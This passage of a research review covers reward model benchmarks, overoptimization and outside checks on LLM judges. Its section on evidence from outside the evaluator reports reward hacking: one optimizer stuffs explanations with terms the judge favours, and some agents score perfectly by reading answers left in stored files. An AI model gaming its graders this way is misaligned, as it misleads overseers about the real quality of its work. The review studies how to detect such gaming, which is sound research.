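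In these experiments, a weak search gained little, which is a milder failure than a strong search making responses worse. Landesberg excludes repeated optimization against the same judge from the study.

### Benchmark scores and trained policies

To find out whether test accuracy predicts the results of training, researchers have to take many reward models and optimize a policy against each. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, did this cheaply by training ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model in turn served as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how much of the possible improvement survived when the policy optimized the proxy instead of the gold model:

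(gold score after optimizing the proxy − starting gold score) / (gold score after optimizing the gold model − starting gold score)

The rank correlation between the proxy's accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. The 90 pairs share ten models, so they provide less evidence than 90 independent experiments would.

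Wen and colleagues then varied which responses the test used. The most informative tests paired a middling response with a poor one for best-of-n, and a top response with a middling one for PPO. The researchers attribute this difference to PPO's more aggressive optimization, which makes it matter more whether the proxy and gold models agree about the best responses. This suggests that developers should choose test responses according to how strong the optimizer will be. Drawing the test responses from the policy did not consistently help.

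Malik and colleagues found a larger difference between the two optimizers. Across 113 reward models, scores on their benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with average best-of-16 performance on seven tasks. They also ran PPO with 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores were somewhat predictive of poor policies, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. The exceptions were reward models from a different model family than the policy and those trained on different prompts from the ones used in PPO, which produced much worse policies. They conclude that high accuracy is necessary for successful training but not sufficient.

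However, they reported only the best checkpoint from each reward model's PPO runs, so their results show a policy's peak performance but not how much it declined afterwards. Two reward models whose policies reached the same peak would get the same result, even if training remained stable with one and collapsed just after the peak with the other. A benchmark that predicted these results perfectly could still fail to predict overoptimization.

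Frick, Li and colleagues used human votes as the final measure in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). They sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Nine reward models each picked a preferred response to every prompt, and the researchers trained a copy of Llama on each reward model's choices. Users of Chatbot Arena then compared these policies in 12,190 blind votes.

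The best predictor of a policy's rating was the reward model's accuracy on pairs that people had already judged, with a correlation of 0.77. Using each reward model's accuracy on its weakest categories of prompt, instead of its average accuracy, raised the correlation to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any category, so a good average is not enough. Scores on the older RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings, perhaps because the researchers had chosen reward models that already did well on it. A reward model with 340 billion parameters produced a policy rated 1,172, no better than the untrained Llama at 1,178.

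With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also chose the best predictors after trying many metrics and categories, so the correlation would probably be lower for new reward models.

The training method also matters. Frick and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which here trained the policy on a fixed set of its own earlier responses, so unlike in PPO, the policy could not generate new responses to exploit the reward model. They also plotted best-of-n accuracy for up to 32 samples. On a programming benchmark, accuracy declined for many of the reward models as the number of samples grew. Measures from these curves predicted the DPO results less well than plain accuracy did, but the researchers think these measures may be more useful for methods with a higher risk of overoptimization.

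### Measuring overoptimization directly

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tried to predict results from the overoptimization curve itself. They ran best-of-n with up to 1,024 samples on 500 competition problems in mathematics, using 14 public reward models. For each one, they fitted a curve f(d) to the gold score and another curve g(d) to the proxy score, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The degree of overoptimization is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the gold curve:

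γ = ∫ |f(d) − g(d)| dd / ∫ f(d) dd

A reward model whose scores matched the gold scores throughout would have γ = 0. With correct answers as the gold standard, γ explained more than 70 percent of the variance in PPO results. It also predicted best-of-64 results on the same problems, but this barely counts as a forecast because best-of-64 is one point on the curve used to calculate γ.

Measuring γ took more than 500,000 model responses per reward model, so Kim and colleagues compared 16 designs for a test that would predict it with less computation. One design, modelled on the mathematics section of RewardBench, paired correct solutions written by people with wrong ones from a version of GPT-4 without preference training. It explained only 3 percent of the variation in γ. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could often tell them apart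 without checking the mathematics. A design with three correct and three wrong solutions from a variety of models explained 94 percent of the variation.

The test design that best predicted γ explained about 90 percent of its variation but 74 percent of the variation in PPO results. Another design predicted PPO results best, explaining over 83 percent of their variation. Kim and colleagues see this as Goodhart's law applied to benchmarks. With 14 reward models and 16 designs, some of the difference may also be due to chance.

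Studies disagree about how useful the benchmarks are. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that reward models with higher scores on its own test give larger gains from best-of-n in programming and mathematics. Kim and colleagues found only a weak relation between scores on existing benchmarks and results in mathematics, and a strong negative relation for *RM-Bench* on safety tasks. *RM-Bench* scores may therefore be informative for some tasks and policies but not for others.

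The evidence is strongest for predicting the results of small best-of-n searches and for ruling out poor reward models before PPO. It is weak for predicting when the gold score will start to fall in a long training run, and Wang's blind test of early-warning measures was inconclusive.

### Evidence from outside the evaluator

If a developer can't predict a failure, the next best thing is to detect it early, but the evaluator's own scores may show only improvement. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running self-improving agents on tasks that included contract review and legal compliance. One language model proposes a change to the agent's instructions, another grades the results, and the system keeps changes that raise the score.

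In one case, the share of the agent's explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The optimizer had found that the judge favoured certain standard terms, so it added a preamble full of them to every explanation. The agent's precision at finding faulty clauses did not change. Precision could be measured independently of the judge because the compliance tests included human reviewers' decisions on which clauses were faulty.

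In another case, agents scored 47 out of 47 on a contract test by reading answers left in stored files. Without access to the files, agents scored 68.1 percent. One of the stored answers exposed the cheating because it wrongly reported an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation, which no honest agent would have done. Wahi now plants impossible cases so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

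Wahi argues that judges should only advise, and that deterministic checks (fixed rules run by a program) should make the final decision. These checks limit the size of each change, make sure the output can still be read, and reverse any change that lowers the measured pass rate. In about 50 rounds of optimization, they blocked or reversed 13 changes, including one that had lowered a pass rate from 88.9 to 33.3 percent.

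A deterministic rule still depends on a judge when it compares pass rates that the judge supplied. Wahi's best evidence of real improvement is a contract test in which the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. This suggests that the agent had not just memorized the training cases, although 10.5 points is only two cases out of 19. But a language model graded both groups, so a phrase that biased its grades upward would have raised both pass rates.

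Different outside checks detect different failures. A hidden test suite rejects a program that gives the wrong output, however well it reads, but misses any fault the tests don't cover. People can notice faults that nobody thought to test for. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly, a fault that anyone reading the policy's responses would probably notice. Fresh labels on the optimized responses are less useful when people can't recognize the error.

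Some judgments have no reliable outside check. Wahi lists three kinds of failure that no deterministic rule can fix, including misjudging which of two defects is more serious and rejecting a valid explanation because its wording differs from the reference. Even where human labels are possible, they may cost too much. In Wahi's code-quality test, engineers scored only 15 of the 54 code directories, and a model tuned to match them scored the other 39. For business advice or a research plan, the outcome may not be known until long after training.

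An imperfect reference can also make evaluators look worse than they are. Afrin and Shihab proved that scores alone cannot reveal an error all the judges share, and they also show that noise in the reference looks exactly like such an error. Suppose five judges and the reference all make independent errors with variance 1. Subtracting the reference from each judge's score adds the same error to all five results. The judges' errors then appear to have a correlation of 0.5, and the panel seems equivalent to about 1.7 independent judges.

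Afrin and Shihab's remedy is to use two references with unrelated errors. One judge's error is measured against the first reference and the other judge's against the second, so the references' errors cancel out of the covariance. They recommend references of different kinds, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge, because two similar language models would probably make some of the same mistakes.

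### A grid of training and deployment optimizers

Researchers could test directly whether training against a weak search prepares an evaluator for a strong one. They would train several evaluators that differ only in which optimizer produced the training responses, then run every optimizer against every evaluator and record the gold scores. The experiments on image classifiers trained with one-step and many-step perturbations used this design, as did those on Boltzmann machines trained and sampled with different numbers of steps.

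For language-model evaluators, published work seems to fill only part of the grid:

| Source of the training responses | Deployed against best-of-n | Deployed against reinforcement learning | Deployed against a targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search against the evaluator | Filled: Gao and colleagues; *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* | Filled: the same two studies | Partly filled: Bukharin and colleagues; Tiwari and colleagues |
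| Best-of-n | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Reinforcement learning | Empty | Filled: Wolf and colleagues | Empty |
| Trained adversary | Empty | Partly filled: Bukharin and colleagues | Partly filled: Bukharin and colleagues |

The most informative missing experiment is to train an evaluator on best-of-n failures and deploy it against reinforcement learning, since best-of-n is the obvious substitute that takes less compute. Bai and colleagues came close in 2022, but they mixed best-of-n responses with others in the training data. Studies that update the evaluator during reinforcement learning usually test it against the same policy that supplied its new training data, so they don't show how it would perform against a different optimizer.

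A fair comparison would give each evaluator the same number of labels, because extra labels reduce overoptimization whatever their source. It would also record the gold score throughout each run instead of keeping only the best checkpoint. It would use tasks with known answers to avoid relying on another reward model as the gold standard. Four evaluators, three optimizers and three random seeds make 36 optimization runs. This is not excessive for small models, since Wolf and colleagues ran 32 for a single configuration, with eight seeds and four rounds.

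The results would show whether developers can trust tests that use little compute. If the evaluator trained on best-of-n failures did about as well under reinforcement learning as the one trained on reinforcement-learning failures, developers could avoid most of the compute that strong search requires. If the first evaluator did well under best-of-n but failed under reinforcement learning, passing a best-of-n test would be poor evidence that an evaluator is safe to train against.

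The grid can include only existing optimizers, but a developer also needs to know about the next one. Researchers could set aside their strongest optimizer, predict its results from the weaker ones, and then run it. In a test of this kind, the best-of-n curve from 2022 was fitted up to 1,000 samples and still held at 60,000. Kim and colleagues came closest to testing prediction across different optimizers, since their best-of-1,024 curves predicted which reward models would do well under PPO. They did not try to predict how long PPO could run before the gold score started to fall.
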